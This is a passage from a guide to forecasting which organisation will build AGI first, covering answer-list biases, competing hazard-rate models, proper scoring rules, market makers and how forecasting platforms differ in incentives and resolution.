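Later work suggests that the effect is real but varies between tasks. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several earlier experiments with 603 Americans. Some participants read questions that suggested two outcomes ("Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?"), and others read versions that suggested many ("Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?"). In one task, participants judged a job applicant's chances when a company was hiring 10 of 100 applicants. Their average answer was 60% with the two-outcome wording and 48% with the many-outcome wording. The effects were mostly smaller than in the original study. The wording had no clear effect when participants answered a question about which share would rise most, or when they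 chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a named share did. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the listed examples were and did not find the effect that support theory predicts. An organiser should therefore test for the bias instead of assuming a fixed correction.

### What to do about "Other"

The "Other" option is the most exposed to these effects because it covers everything the organiser did not name. In June 2026, the Metaculus multiple-choice question had five named answers and an "Other" option, to which forecasters gave 10.5%. The Manifold market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* also has five answers for leading developers, but it splits the rest into three. In November 2025, an unlisted company had 10%, a government or group of governments 9%, and universities, non-profits and independent researchers 0.7%. Together these make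 nearly 20%, about twice the Metaculus figure.

The unpacking effect would produce this result, but this isn't proof of it, because the two crowds are different, the readings are seven months apart, and the Manifold price includes the chance of being judged the leader if nobody has built AGI by 2030.

Sometimes "Other" is the correct answer. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* listed six well-known developers and "Another organization". The final crowd forecast gave OpenAI 29% and "Another organization" 28%, and the latter was correct. This is only a loose guide to forecasting AGI, since small teams can enter a prize competition but probably can't afford to train the most capable models.

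The history of the industry is a better reason to take "Other" seriously. A list of developers written in 2014 would have left out OpenAI (founded in 2015), Anthropic (2021) and xAI (2023). In November 2025, the answers that include these three had a combined probability of 51% in the Manifold market. An organisation that doesn't exist yet has less time to catch up if AGI is close, so the probability given to "Other" should depend on when the forecaster expects AGI.

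A practical approach is to name every developer that gets at least 3% in a pilot and to state next to "Other" that it covers unlisted companies, government projects, universities, and organisations that do not exist yet. The organiser can ask for a probability for each of these four groups and add them up. The separate line for "no organisation by the deadline" keeps doubts about timing out of "Other".

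The list may also need to change while the question is open. If a new company becomes a serious candidate, the organizers have to list it separately from "Other", and people who have already forecast "Other" need to know what happens to their probability. A simple rule is that their old "Other" figure covers the new company until they update. The creator of Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* promised to add answers generously until the end of 2024 and to add none after that.

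### Companies or countries

That market also listed seven American companies separately but grouped all Chinese developers under "A Chinese company", which stood at 3%. Someone who starts by giving each of the nine answers an equal probability would put China at 11%. If the answers were "United States", "China" and "elsewhere", the same person would start China at 33%. The 3% may be a fair estimate, but a reader can't compare it with a figure from a poll that lists countries.

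Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of specificity. For AGI, the organiser should list either companies or countries, depending on which one the forecast's users need. If they need both, forecasters can divide 100% among countries, then divide each country's share among its developers. A forecaster who gives China 12% and DeepSeek half of that has given DeepSeek 6%. If the same forecaster gives DeepSeek 2% on a list of companies, the organiser should ask about the difference.

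A list of countries needs a rule for developers with ties to more than one, such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. The resolution rules also have to match the question's title. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* resolves to Yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030. Its price of 60% is therefore a forecast of whether either country will make an announcement by then, and doesn't show which country is ahead.

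### One multiple-choice question or several yes/no questions

An organiser could also ask a separate yes/no question about each company, but the probabilities may add up to more than 100%. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, 52 doctors read about a heart attack patient, and each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The doctors knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. When the researchers gave medical students only two outcomes, survival in hospital and death in hospital, the averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. Two-outcome questions don't always work so well. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100%.

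The probabilities in Metaculus' four questions about types of institution totalled 113%, and the excess may come partly from the same cause. *Support Theory* also reports a larger excess when the evidence fits several possibilities at once, as AI news often does. If researchers publish a training method that every laboratory can use, forecasters may raise the probabilities for OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet on their separate pages, even though only one can be first.

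Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 100%. For example, 45%, 40%, 30% and 25% add up to 140%, and become about 32%, 29%, 21% and 18%. But this leaves no probability for developers that had no question of their own, and it doesn't show which of the four figures was too high.

A multiple-choice question is better for finding out who will be first, but it only ensures that the probabilities add up to 100%, not that they are divided correctly among the answers. In the Münster experiment, the market prices for each list also had to add up to close to 100%, but how that total was divided still depended on the list. Separate questions are the right choice when several answers can be true. For example, Manifold has had separate options for OpenAI and Anthropic announcing AGI before 2027, and both could resolve to Yes.

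### Testing the list on random halves of a panel

An organiser can measure partition dependence by giving random halves of a panel different lists of answers. Suppose one half sees companies A, B and C and "Other", while the other half sees the same list plus four more companies. The first half's probability for "Other" should match the second half's total for the four added companies and "Other". Random assignment makes the halves similar on average, so a gap too large to be due to chance comes from the difference in lists.

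A simple model can turn the gap into an estimate of the bias. It treats each answer as a weighted average of an equal share and what the person believes:

answer = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × belief

Suppose "Other" gets 16% on the short list and the matching answers on the long list total 31%. The equal share is one answer in four (25%) on the short list and five in eight (62.5%) on the long one. The equal shares differ by 37.5 points and the totals by 15, so *w*, the weight on the equal share, is 15 ÷ 37.5, or 0.4. The belief that fits both lists is then 10%, since 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 and 0.4 × 62.5 + 0.6 × 10 = 31. Both totals are too high, so averaging them would not remove the bias. The calculation assumes that the longer list didn't remind anyone of a company they had overlooked, which the organiser can check by asking the forecasters.

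The test needs a fairly large panel. In most of Ding and Feldman's questions, individual answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 20 points. With that spread and the usual 5% significance level, an organiser needs about 63 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. With 15 in each half, the gap would have to be about 20 points for the same chance of detection. An organiser with a small panel can instead give every member both lists some weeks apart, though some will remember their first answers.

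### The race as competing hazard rates

After listing the possible answers, a forecaster needs a method other than intuition for assigning probabilities. One method is to estimate each organisation's hazard rate, which is its chance of building AGI per unit of time, given that nobody has built it yet.

Suppose company A has a hazard rate of 0.12 a year, B 0.09, C 0.06 and all others together 0.03. In any given month before anyone has built AGI, A then has about a 1% chance of building it, and the total for everyone is about 2.5%. A's share of the total is 40% every month, so A has a 40% chance of being first, B 30%, C 20% and the others 10%.

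When the rates change over time, the forecaster has to add up the chances period by period. Organisation *i*'s chance of being first is:

*P*ᵢ = ∫ *h*ᵢ(*t*) × *S*(*t*) d*t*, from now (*t* = 0) onwards

Here *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the organisation's hazard rate at time *t*, and *S*(*t*) is the chance that nobody has succeeded by then. If all the hazard rates add up to a constant *H*, then *S*(*t*) is e^(−*Ht*). With *H* at 0.30 per year, the probability of "no organisation by the deadline" on a ten-year question is e^(−3), or about 5%.

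Now suppose that after two years C opens a large data centre and new competitors arrive, changing the rates to 0.12 for A, 0.09 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.07 for the others. The chance that nobody succeeds in the first two years is e^(−0.6), or 54.9%, which leaves a 45.1% chance that someone does. A has 40% of that, or 18.0 percentage points. After two years the total rate is 0.40 and A's share is 30%, so A gets another 16.5 points from the remaining 54.9%, for a total of 34.5%. C gets 9.0 points from the first period and 16.5 from the second, for a total of 25.5%.

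| | Constant rates | C and others speed up after two years | The same change, with every rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| B | 30% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
| C | 20% | 25.5% | 27.4% |
| Others | 10% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Years until AGI is as likely as not to exist | 2.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The last column shows why longer timelines help organisations that are now behind. Halving every rate doesn't directly favour any organisation, but it makes the race more likely to last until C's data centre opens, which raises C's probability above B's.

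This depends on C's improvement coming at a fixed date. If slower progress also delayed the data centre to year four, the result would be the same as in the middle column. If A sped up instead, perhaps by using its own models to do research, a longer race would help the leader. A forecaster who expects a long race should therefore say what will help the trailing companies catch up, and when.

### Evidence for the rates

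Forecasts of when AGI will arrive give an idea of the total rate. Dividing that rate among organisations requires evidence of their relative strength, and no available measure is good enough on its own.

Model rankings are the most direct evidence of which company is ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the highest score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. All four are OpenAI models, but the scores are too far apart in time to show whether a rival led in between. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that growth since September 2024 had been 14 points a year. At that pace, a company 3.5 points behind the leader is about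 three months behind.

The lead has also changed within months on other rankings. A Google model led ARC Prize's first ARC-AGI-3 results in March 2026 with 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led after a revision in April with 0.50%, though these scores are too low to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 30% by late July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 62.7% in September with the Standard harness. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 on 7 September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

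The more often the lead changes, the less useful today's ranking is for predicting who will lead at a distant date. Suppose three companies are equally good in the long run, the lead changes hands twice a year on average, and each of the other two is equally likely to take it. Today's leader then has a 48% chance of leading in six months and a 37% chance in a year, barely above the one in three chance it would have if we ignored today's ranking. Public rankings also leave out the models that companies keep private.

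Computing power changes more slowly than rankings because data centres take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. xAI led neither of the rankings above in September, so having the largest site was not enough. A company may also spread its computers over many sites or rent them from others, so total computing power for training is a better measure than the size of one site.

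Staff also matter, but news about them is easy to misread. In November 2023, OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of its employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A trader on Manifold wrote that Microsoft would be the obvious leader in the immediate future, but Altman returned to OpenAI within days. A forecaster who had moved most of OpenAI's hazard rate to Microsoft would have had to move it back. It would have been better to estimate the chance that the staff would leave and move only that fraction of the hazard rate.

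Forecasters should try several sets of rates that fit the evidence. If B's chance ranges from 15% to 35% across them, a forecast of 25.9% looks more precise than it is.

### Where the model fails

The simple version assumes that each company's rate is independent of what the others do, which is wrong if they share a breakthrough. If someone publishes the missing method, every rate may jump in the same week, and the company with the most spare computers may win. A forecaster can calculate each company's chance separately for a world in which the method spreads and one in which it stays secret, then average the two, weighted by how likely each world is. If A has a 30% chance in the first world and 45% in the second, and the two are equally likely, A's overall chance is 37.5%.

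Theft and copying make one company's rate depend on another's progress. As A gets closer to AGI, C has more to steal or copy, so C's rate rises. If the winner is whoever announces first, a thief could win with A's system while A is still testing it.

A pause by one company can reduce its chance of being first. With the constant rates above, suppose A stops work for a year while the others continue. Somebody else then has a 16.5% chance of succeeding during the pause, and A's overall chance falls from 40% to 33.4%, about the same as B's 33.3%. If everyone pauses for a year, the date moves back but each company's chance of being first stays the same. Shelving a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, can have the same effect as a pause when the question counts announcements, even if work continues inside the company.

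A government takeover can change who counts as the winner even if the same people do the work. Suppose A has a 40% chance of being first, and a 20% chance of being government-owned by then. If the question counts the owner as the winner, 8 of A's 40 percentage points go to the government. The forecaster can move these points after running the model, unless the takeover would also slow the project down.

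### Two checks for consistency

Forecasters can check their answers against related questions. Anyone who gives the companies on the list a total of 90% should give at least 90% to the first AGI coming from a for-profit corporation, because an unlisted company could also win. On Metaculus, the five answers besides "Other" totalled 89.5% in June 2026, while the yes/no question about for-profit corporations stood at 87% in July. If all five are for-profit companies, the two figures are inconsistent by at least 2.5 points. A gap that small between different crowds a month apart is no cause for concern. If one person's answers were inconsistent by 20 points, the organiser should ask which answer they want to change.

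The other check compares the hazard rates with the forecaster's own timeline. In June 2026, Metaculus users' central estimate for the first general AI system was December 2032, about 6.5 years away. Suppose a forecaster accepts that date but used the rates from the example in which C speeds up after two years. Those rates imply a 50% chance of AGI within 2.2 years, so they are too high for her timeline.

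To fix this, she can keep the proportions and scale the total rate. Let that rate be *H* for the first two years and, as in the example, a third higher after that. Over 6.5 years it adds up to 2*H* + 4.5 × (4/3)*H*, or 8*H*. For a 50% chance by that date, 8*H* must equal 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), so *H* is about 0.087 a year instead of 0.30. A's chance of being first is then 31.6%, B's 23.7%, C's 28.4% and the others' 16.3%. If she still thinks B is more likely than C to be first, she has to change either her date or what she expects C to gain in two years' time.

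## Choosing a platform: how each one collects forecasts and rewards accuracy

Forecasters who have estimated a probability for each developer need a reason to report it honestly. Some scoring rules accidentally reward exaggeration. On a prediction market, a trader who thinks a price is wrong may not trade, because correcting it would tie up her money for years.

### Who asks, who answers and who decides

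The five main platforms differ in who controls the question and what forecasters can win. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus and the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from Good Judgment Open (GJ Open) explain how those two sites combine many forecasts into one public figure. The other three platforms are markets, where the figure comes from the price.

| | Who can ask | Who answers, and for what | Public figure | Who resolves |
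|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Users, after a review | Registered users, for scores, medals and some cash prizes | Median forecast, with more weight on recent ones | Metaculus staff |
| GJ Open | Good Judgment, the company behind it; users can suggest questions | Registered users, for leaderboard places | Mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts | Good Judgment |
| Manifold | Anyone | Anyone with an account, for play money | Market price | The question's creator, though moderators can overrule |
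| Kalshi | Kalshi; users can suggest markets | Traders with verified accounts, for real money | Market price | Kalshi |
| Polymarket | Polymarket; users can suggest markets | Traders, for real money | Usually the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell | Proposers who post a bond; holders of a crypto token vote on disputes |

The last column matters a great deal for AGI, because resolving the question will probably require someone's judgement. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* reserve resolution for the site's administrators and forbid questions that leave it to the author or other users. The administrators also usually reject a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they think it is important enough. On Metaculus, the panel in the model question above could publish an opinion, but the administrators would decide how the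 question resolves.

Manifold gives the organiser much more freedom because it lets creators use their own judgement, even on questions as subjective as whether they will enjoy something. But only moderators and staff can annul a market, so the creator would need their help whenever the model question requires annulment.

GJ Open can consult outside experts or void a question when the outcome is unclear. It generally won't say in advance how it would treat a hypothetical case, so an organiser can't check edge cases with the people who will decide them.

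### Closed polls

An organiser who wants to poll only chosen people, or to keep their answers confidential, can use a private instance of Metaculus. This is a separate copy of the platform for an organisation's own staff or guests, with the same question types and its own record of who forecast well. The Metaculus code is also open source, so an organisation with programmers could run a copy itself. Metaculus has also experimented with letting invited forecasters run their own spaces on the site, largely outside its usual moderation.

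In *Now You Can Share & Embed All Question Types*, christian (2023) announced that every type of Metaculus question could be embedded in other websites. A think tank could put the live forecast in an article, but the question and its forecasters would still be on the public Metaculus site.

A closed poll also prevents cheating with puppet accounts, because the organiser of an invited panel knows who holds each account. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes how someone scored against the crowd could make her own forecasts look better by registering puppet accounts and making bad forecasts with them.

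### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Most scoring of multiple-choice questions uses one of two formulas. For the Brier score, the platform codes the answer that came true as 1 and the others as 0, takes the difference between each forecast probability and this code, squares the differences and adds them up:

Brier score = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *q*ᵢ is the probability for answer *i* and *o*ᵢ is its code. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The log score is ln *q*, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the answer that came true. It is 0 for a forecast of 100% and gets more negative as that probability falls.

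Suppose a forecaster believes Lab A has a 50% chance of being first, Lab B 30% and everyone else 20%. The table compares three reports she could make. The last two columns show averages over the outcomes, weighted by her own beliefs.

| Report (A / B / others) | Brier if A wins | Brier if B wins | Brier if another wins | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
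| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 | −1.03 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0.68 | −1.12 |
| Equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.10 |

If she exaggerates and A wins, she gets a very good score, but her losses in the other cases outweigh the gain. The honest report has the best expected score under both formulas, and the same is true for any set of beliefs. If she believes *p*ᵢ and reports *q*ᵢ, her expected Brier score is:

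1 − Σ *p*ᵢ² + Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²

Her report affects only the last sum, which is zero when the report matches her beliefs and positive otherwise. Under the log score, a false report worsens her average score by Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), which is also zero only when she is honest. A rule that gives forecasters their best average score when they report their true beliefs is called a proper scoring rule.

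Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. Suppose a platform scored each forecaster by the probability she had put on the correct answer. The honest report would then score 0.38 on average (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a report of 100% for A would score 0.50, so forecasters would do best by putting 100% on the answer they thought most likely.

The two proper rules differ most at low probabilities. Suppose an unlisted start-up builds AGI first, and one forecaster had given "Other" 5% and another 1%. Their log scores differ widely, at −3.0 and −4.6, while the part of the Brier score that comes from "Other" only rises from 0.90 to 0.98. Metaculus chose log scores because it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. That is a good reason to prefer them for this question too, since the winner may be a company nobody listed.

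GJ Open also has a scoring rule that gives credit for near misses when the answers have an order, such as date ranges, but it doesn't help with a list of companies.

### How Metaculus builds on the log score

Log scores are always negative, which confused users, so Metaculus converts them into two others. The Baseline score compares a forecast with equal shares. It is 0 for someone who gives every answer the same probability and 100 for a perfect forecast. With *N* answers, that works out as:

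Baseline score = 100 × (1 + ln *q* / ln *N*)

On a question with six answers, a forecaster who gave the winner 40% gets +49, and one who gave it 5% gets −67.

The Peer score is the average difference between one person's log score and each of the others', multiplied by 100. If three people give the winner 50%, 25% and 10%, their Peer scores are +115, +11 and −126, which add up to zero. Comparing people on the same question corrects for how hard it is. In the Lab A example, even a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would expect a Brier score of 0.62, so if she wants to keep her average low, she has a reason to skip the question. By contrast, her Peer score depends only on how her forecast compares with those of the others who answered.

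A forecaster could still do fairly well by copying the crowd. To discourage this, Metaculus hides the combined forecast at the start of many questions, by default for two or three days. An organiser who wants independent opinions can use the forecasts from this period.

Both scores are averages over a question's whole scheduled life. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero, which can seem unfair because a forecaster who was right gets a small score. The effect is large for the Metaculus question on who will build AGI first, which runs for about 50 years. If it resolved after five, a forecaster who had given the winner 40% from the start would have earned +49 for five years and nothing for the other 45, for a final Baseline score of about +5.

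### Why early endings distort scores on GJ Open

GJ Open compares a forecaster's daily Brier scores with the crowd's median score, then multiplies the average difference by her participation rate, the share of possible days on which she had a forecast. Sempere and Lawsen showed that this rule is not proper for questions that can end early. Suppose a forecaster could forecast for only the first ten days of a 100-day question. Her participation rate would be 100% if the question resolved on day ten, but 10% if it ran its full length. Early days therefore count for more when the event happens and ends the question early than when it doesn't happen.

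In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as No after a year. If the forecaster says *q* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards, her expected score, leaving out a constant factor, is:

0.1 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *q*²

If the event never happens, a wrong forecast in the first two weeks barely affects a forecaster's average score, because 50 good weeks dilute it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting about 74% in those two weeks.

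A question about who will build AGI by a deadline has the same structure. It can resolve to a company at any time, but to "no organisation by the deadline" only at the end. Suppose a question lasts five years and there is a 10% chance that somebody announces AGI after exactly one year, and otherwise nobody does. A forecaster trying to maximise points should start by giving the developers a combined probability of about 36%.

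GJ Open's leaderboards create another incentive in the same direction. The site groups questions into contests called challenges. If an event happens before a challenge ends, its question counts towards that challenge's leaderboard, but a question that is still open moves to a later challenge. Forecasters competing in the first challenge can therefore ignore the possibility that the event doesn't happen before it ends.

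It's unclear how many forecasters respond to these incentives. Sempere and Lawsen found that the crowd's forecast on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started suspiciously high, which fits their theory, but one question is weak evidence. They suspected that people learn such habits from their scores without noticing. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's in-house platform for its Superforecasters, people it selects for their unusually accurate records, uses a proper scoring rule. GJ Open's scoring page, last updated in August 2023, still describes the participation rate.

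The remedy is to weight each day by the question's scheduled length, as Metaculus does with its zeros after an early resolution.

### Why prizes for rank reward extreme forecasts

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters want the highest expected score. If they want to finish first, taking risks can improve their chances. Suppose 100 people enter a contest with a single question, the best score wins, and everyone believes the chances are 50% for Lab A, 30% for Lab B and 20% for others. If they all report honestly, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize if the organiser draws lots. If one forecaster puts 100% on Lab B while the rest report honestly, she has a 30% chance of winning outright, even though she thinks Lab A is more likely.

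Sempere and Lawsen simulated less extreme cases. They put a perfect predictor, who knows the true probabilities, in a five-question tournament against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one forecast, and 17.3% when she distorted two. They picked the best of many distortions they tried, so the real gain is probably somewhat smaller. In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, five skilled forecasters each took their forecast closest to 50% and randomly changed it to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than skilled forecasters who were honest, and so did unskilled ones who got lucky. The benefit of distorting a single forecast fell sharply once a tournament had about ten questions.

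Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts. At the time of the paper, nine of the top ten Metaculus forecasters had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they answered, and the other on 60%. One top forecaster said he had cut back on comments because sharing wasn't in his interest, especially when there was money to win.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has made a forecaster's share of a tournament's prize money proportional to the square of her total Peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. There is no longer a big jump in money between third and fourth place, but squaring still rewards some risk. A forecaster who is certain to get a total of 10 has a prize weight of 100. If she gambles on an even chance of 0 or 20, her average total is the same but her average weight is 200. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments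 with enough independent questions, because the luck on separate gambles tends to even out. A tournament about AGI might have few questions, and one breakthrough could decide most of them, so the luck might not even out. Metaculus can reduce this problem by giving strongly correlated questions less weight.

Its medals still go to the top 5%, so forecasters who want one for their CVs have some reason to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that organisers could instead award prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. If tickets are proportional to the score, a forecaster's chance of winning depends on her expected score, so she gains little by gambling. Rewarding a group for its combined forecast would also give members a reason to share what they know.

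### How a market turns trades into probabilities

On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders mostly trade with one another through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Nobody can trade until someone makes an offer. Some markets solve this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The best-known design is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule.

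The program keeps track of how many shares of each answer it has sold. Each share pays $1 if its answer comes true. If *q*ᵢ is now the number of shares sold of answer *i*, traders must have paid the program a total that follows this cost function:

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

A purchase costs the difference between *C* after the trade and *C* before it. The price of answer *i* is e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of that expression over all the answers, so the prices always add up to 100%. The number *b* sets how much money it takes to move the prices.

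With three equally likely answers and *b* = 100, *C* starts at 100 × ln 3, or $109.86, and each price is 33.3%. If a trader buys 50 shares of Lab A, *C* rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 2), or $129.44, so she pays about $19.60. Lab A's price rises to 45.2% and the other two each fall to 27.4%. If Lab A wins, her shares pay $50 and her profit is about $30.40.

Apart from rounding, that profit equals 100 × (ln 0.452 − ln 0.333), so the trader earns *b* times the improvement in the log score from the old price to the new one. If Lab A loses, she pays *b* times the drop in the log score. A trader who plans to hold her shares to the end therefore does best, on average, by moving the price to the probability she believes, just as a forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

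The organiser pays for this service. According to Gnosis' *LMSR Primer*, a guide to blockchain software for such markets, a program offering *n* answers needs funding of *b* × ln *n*, which is also the most it can lose (about $110 in the example). With *b* = 1,000, the organiser would risk $1,099, but buying the same 50 shares would raise Lab A's probability only from 33.3% to 34.5%.

Manifold first matches a trade with any limit orders (offers at a fixed price) and sends the rest to its market maker, which uses a different formula. For yes/no questions, the market maker is a program called Maniswap, which holds a pool of Yes and No shares. Manifold's *Maniswap* gives an example of its simplest form. Suppose the pool holds 3 Yes and 2 No shares, and the program keeps their product at 6. The probability is the No shares divided by the total, 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. A trader pays 1 mana, Manifold's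 play money, for Yes. The program turns this into one share of each kind, which makes 4 Yes and 3 No, and gives the trader 2 Yes shares to bring the product back to 6. The pool now has 2 Yes and 3 No, so the probability is 60%, a rise of 20 points from 1 mana because the pool is so small.

Multiple-choice questions have one such pool for each answer, and the program links the pools so that the probabilities add up to 100%. When someone adds mana to the pools, the program throws away the shares that don't fit the current prices. In *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), the Manifold user Eliza describes a three-answer market at 80%, 10% and 10%, where adding 1,000 mana would increase the pools' value by only 377. An organiser who wants a deep multiple-choice market on Manifold should put the mana in at the start, while the probabilities are still equal.

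### Questions that take years to settle

A correct bet on AGI may not pay out for years. Suppose a contract will pay $1 in five years if Lab A wins, and a trader who can earn 4% a year on savings thinks the chance is 50%. A dollar saved today would grow to 1.04⁵, or about $1.22, so the contract is worth 0.50 ÷ 1.22, or about 41 cents, to her. The opposite contract is also worth 41 cents to her, and it costs $1 minus Lab A's price, so she would buy it only if Lab A's price were at least 59 cents. Between 41 and 59 cents, she buys neither. Lab A's price could therefore stay at 58 cents even if every trader thought its chance was 50%.

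The gap is just as much of a problem for less likely winners. A trader who gives Lab B a 20% chance would buy at 16 cents or less and bet against it at 34 cents or more. If the contract lasts ten years, the trader who believes the chance is 50% would not trade at prices between 34 and 66 cents.

Interest on positions can shrink these gaps. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. With 4% available elsewhere, the trader gives up only half a percentage point a year, so her gap narrows to roughly 49 to 51 cents. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time and has already lowered it from an initial 4.05%, so traders can't count on 3.50% for five years.

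Polymarket has paid a variable 4% yield on some long-running markets. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi’s Weekly Volume Surge* lists political and geopolitical questions among them, such as the 2028 US presidential race. An AGI contract may not qualify.

Manifold lends its users play money against their positions instead. Each day, they can claim free loans of 1% to 3% of their positions' value, up to a limit, and spend them on other markets. A market qualifies only if it has more than ten traders and meets certain other conditions. Paying members can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year. *Scoring Rules*, a guide on a forum for AI researchers, notes that without loans, a ranking by profit discourages people from forecasting on long-term questions.

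Forecast aggregation sites don't tie up anyone's money, but forecasters may lose interest long before they get a score. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top forecaster's comment on whether the US government would sue one of three technology companies. He wrote that he would earn a lot of points if the question resolved Yes, but that it would probably take five years to resolve No, by which time he wouldn't care, so he had a reason to forecast Yes whatever he believed.

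Old forecasts also accumulate on GJ Open, which carries each one forward until its author changes it and doesn't let people withdraw. Its median score can therefore include people who stopped following AI years ago. An organiser can keep forecasters interested by adding related questions that resolve within months, such as which developer will lead a named ranking on a given date. The scores on these questions show who is paying attention, though skill at predicting rankings may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

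### Thin trading

Most questions about the distant future have few traders, so a single bet can set the price. In the example with *b* = 100, one trader raised Lab A from 33.3% to 45.2% for less than $20. Another trader who is sure that 33.3% was right could push it back, but she would expect to make only about $2.90 and might wait years for it, so even an obvious error may last.

Real-money platforms have far more trading in total. Digital Money Box reports more than $500 million in trades on Kalshi and $430 million on Polymarket in a single week of September 2025. These totals cover everything on each site, so they don't show how much traders have staked on AGI. Before relying on a price, a reader should check that contract's volume, the date of its last trade, and how much money it would take to move the price by five points. If the best offer to buy is at 10 cents and the best offer to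 sell is at 30, the midpoint of 20% means very little.

False news can move prices even in a market with regular trading. In July 2017, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a survey in which the musician Kid Rock led Michigan's sitting senator. On PredictIt, a US political market, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and finished the day at 70. Experts suspected that the survey was a hoax, perhaps intended partly to profit from the price change. A forged benchmark result or a fake leak from an AI laboratory could have the same effect on an AGI market.

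### Trading by people inside the laboratories

Staff at an AI developer may know weeks ahead of the public how a model performed or when the company will announce it. If they trade, the price gets closer to the truth, which is useful to someone who only wants a forecast. But other traders lose money to them, and people who expect to lose to insiders stop trading. Staff may also be able to affect the outcome. On a question about who announces AGI first, an executive could make money by moving an announcement up or delaying it a week.

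US law restricts insider trading on regulated exchanges. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises Kalshi, and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and manipulation, including trading on important confidential information in breach of a duty to keep it secret or after obtaining it by deception. An engineer who bets on an unannounced model would probably break this rule as well as her employment contract. The Commodity Exchange Act separately bars federal employees from trading on non-public information they get through their work. This would cover officials who test models before release. These rules are harder to enforce when traders use crypto wallets that don't carry their names.

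The stakes are lower on the other platforms. Nobody can turn Manifold's mana into cash, so an insider gains mostly status. On Metaculus or GJ Open, an insider's forecast takes no money from anyone unless there is a prize, and it improves the combined forecast. GJ Open shows each person's probabilities, and Sempere and Lawsen note that a good forecaster who suddenly moves to 100% without explanation may have private information. An organiser who invites laboratory staff should ask them to disclose their employer and stay out of any market on the same question.

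### Matching the platform to the purpose

| Purpose | Platform | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A long-running public forecast for a list of developers | Metaculus multiple-choice question | Staff make the final decision, and an early outcome earns small scores |
| A question with a deadline within about a year and a clear public source | GJ Open | The scoring rule favours events that could happen early |
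| A quick question with unusual criteria that the organiser wants to judge | Manifold | Add play money at the start, and check how many people have traded |
| A price backed by real money on whether a company will announce AGI soon | Kalshi or Polymarket | Volume on that contract, interest on positions, and insiders |
| Confidential forecasts from chosen people | Private Metaculus instance | The organiser has to recruit everyone and keep them involved |
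| A test of two different lists of answers on random halves of a panel | Private instance or an ordinary survey form | Members of one half should not see the other list |
| Written reasons as well as probabilities | Private instance with rewards for the group's combined forecast | Individual prizes discourage sharing |

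## Running an expert panel: whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to repeat them

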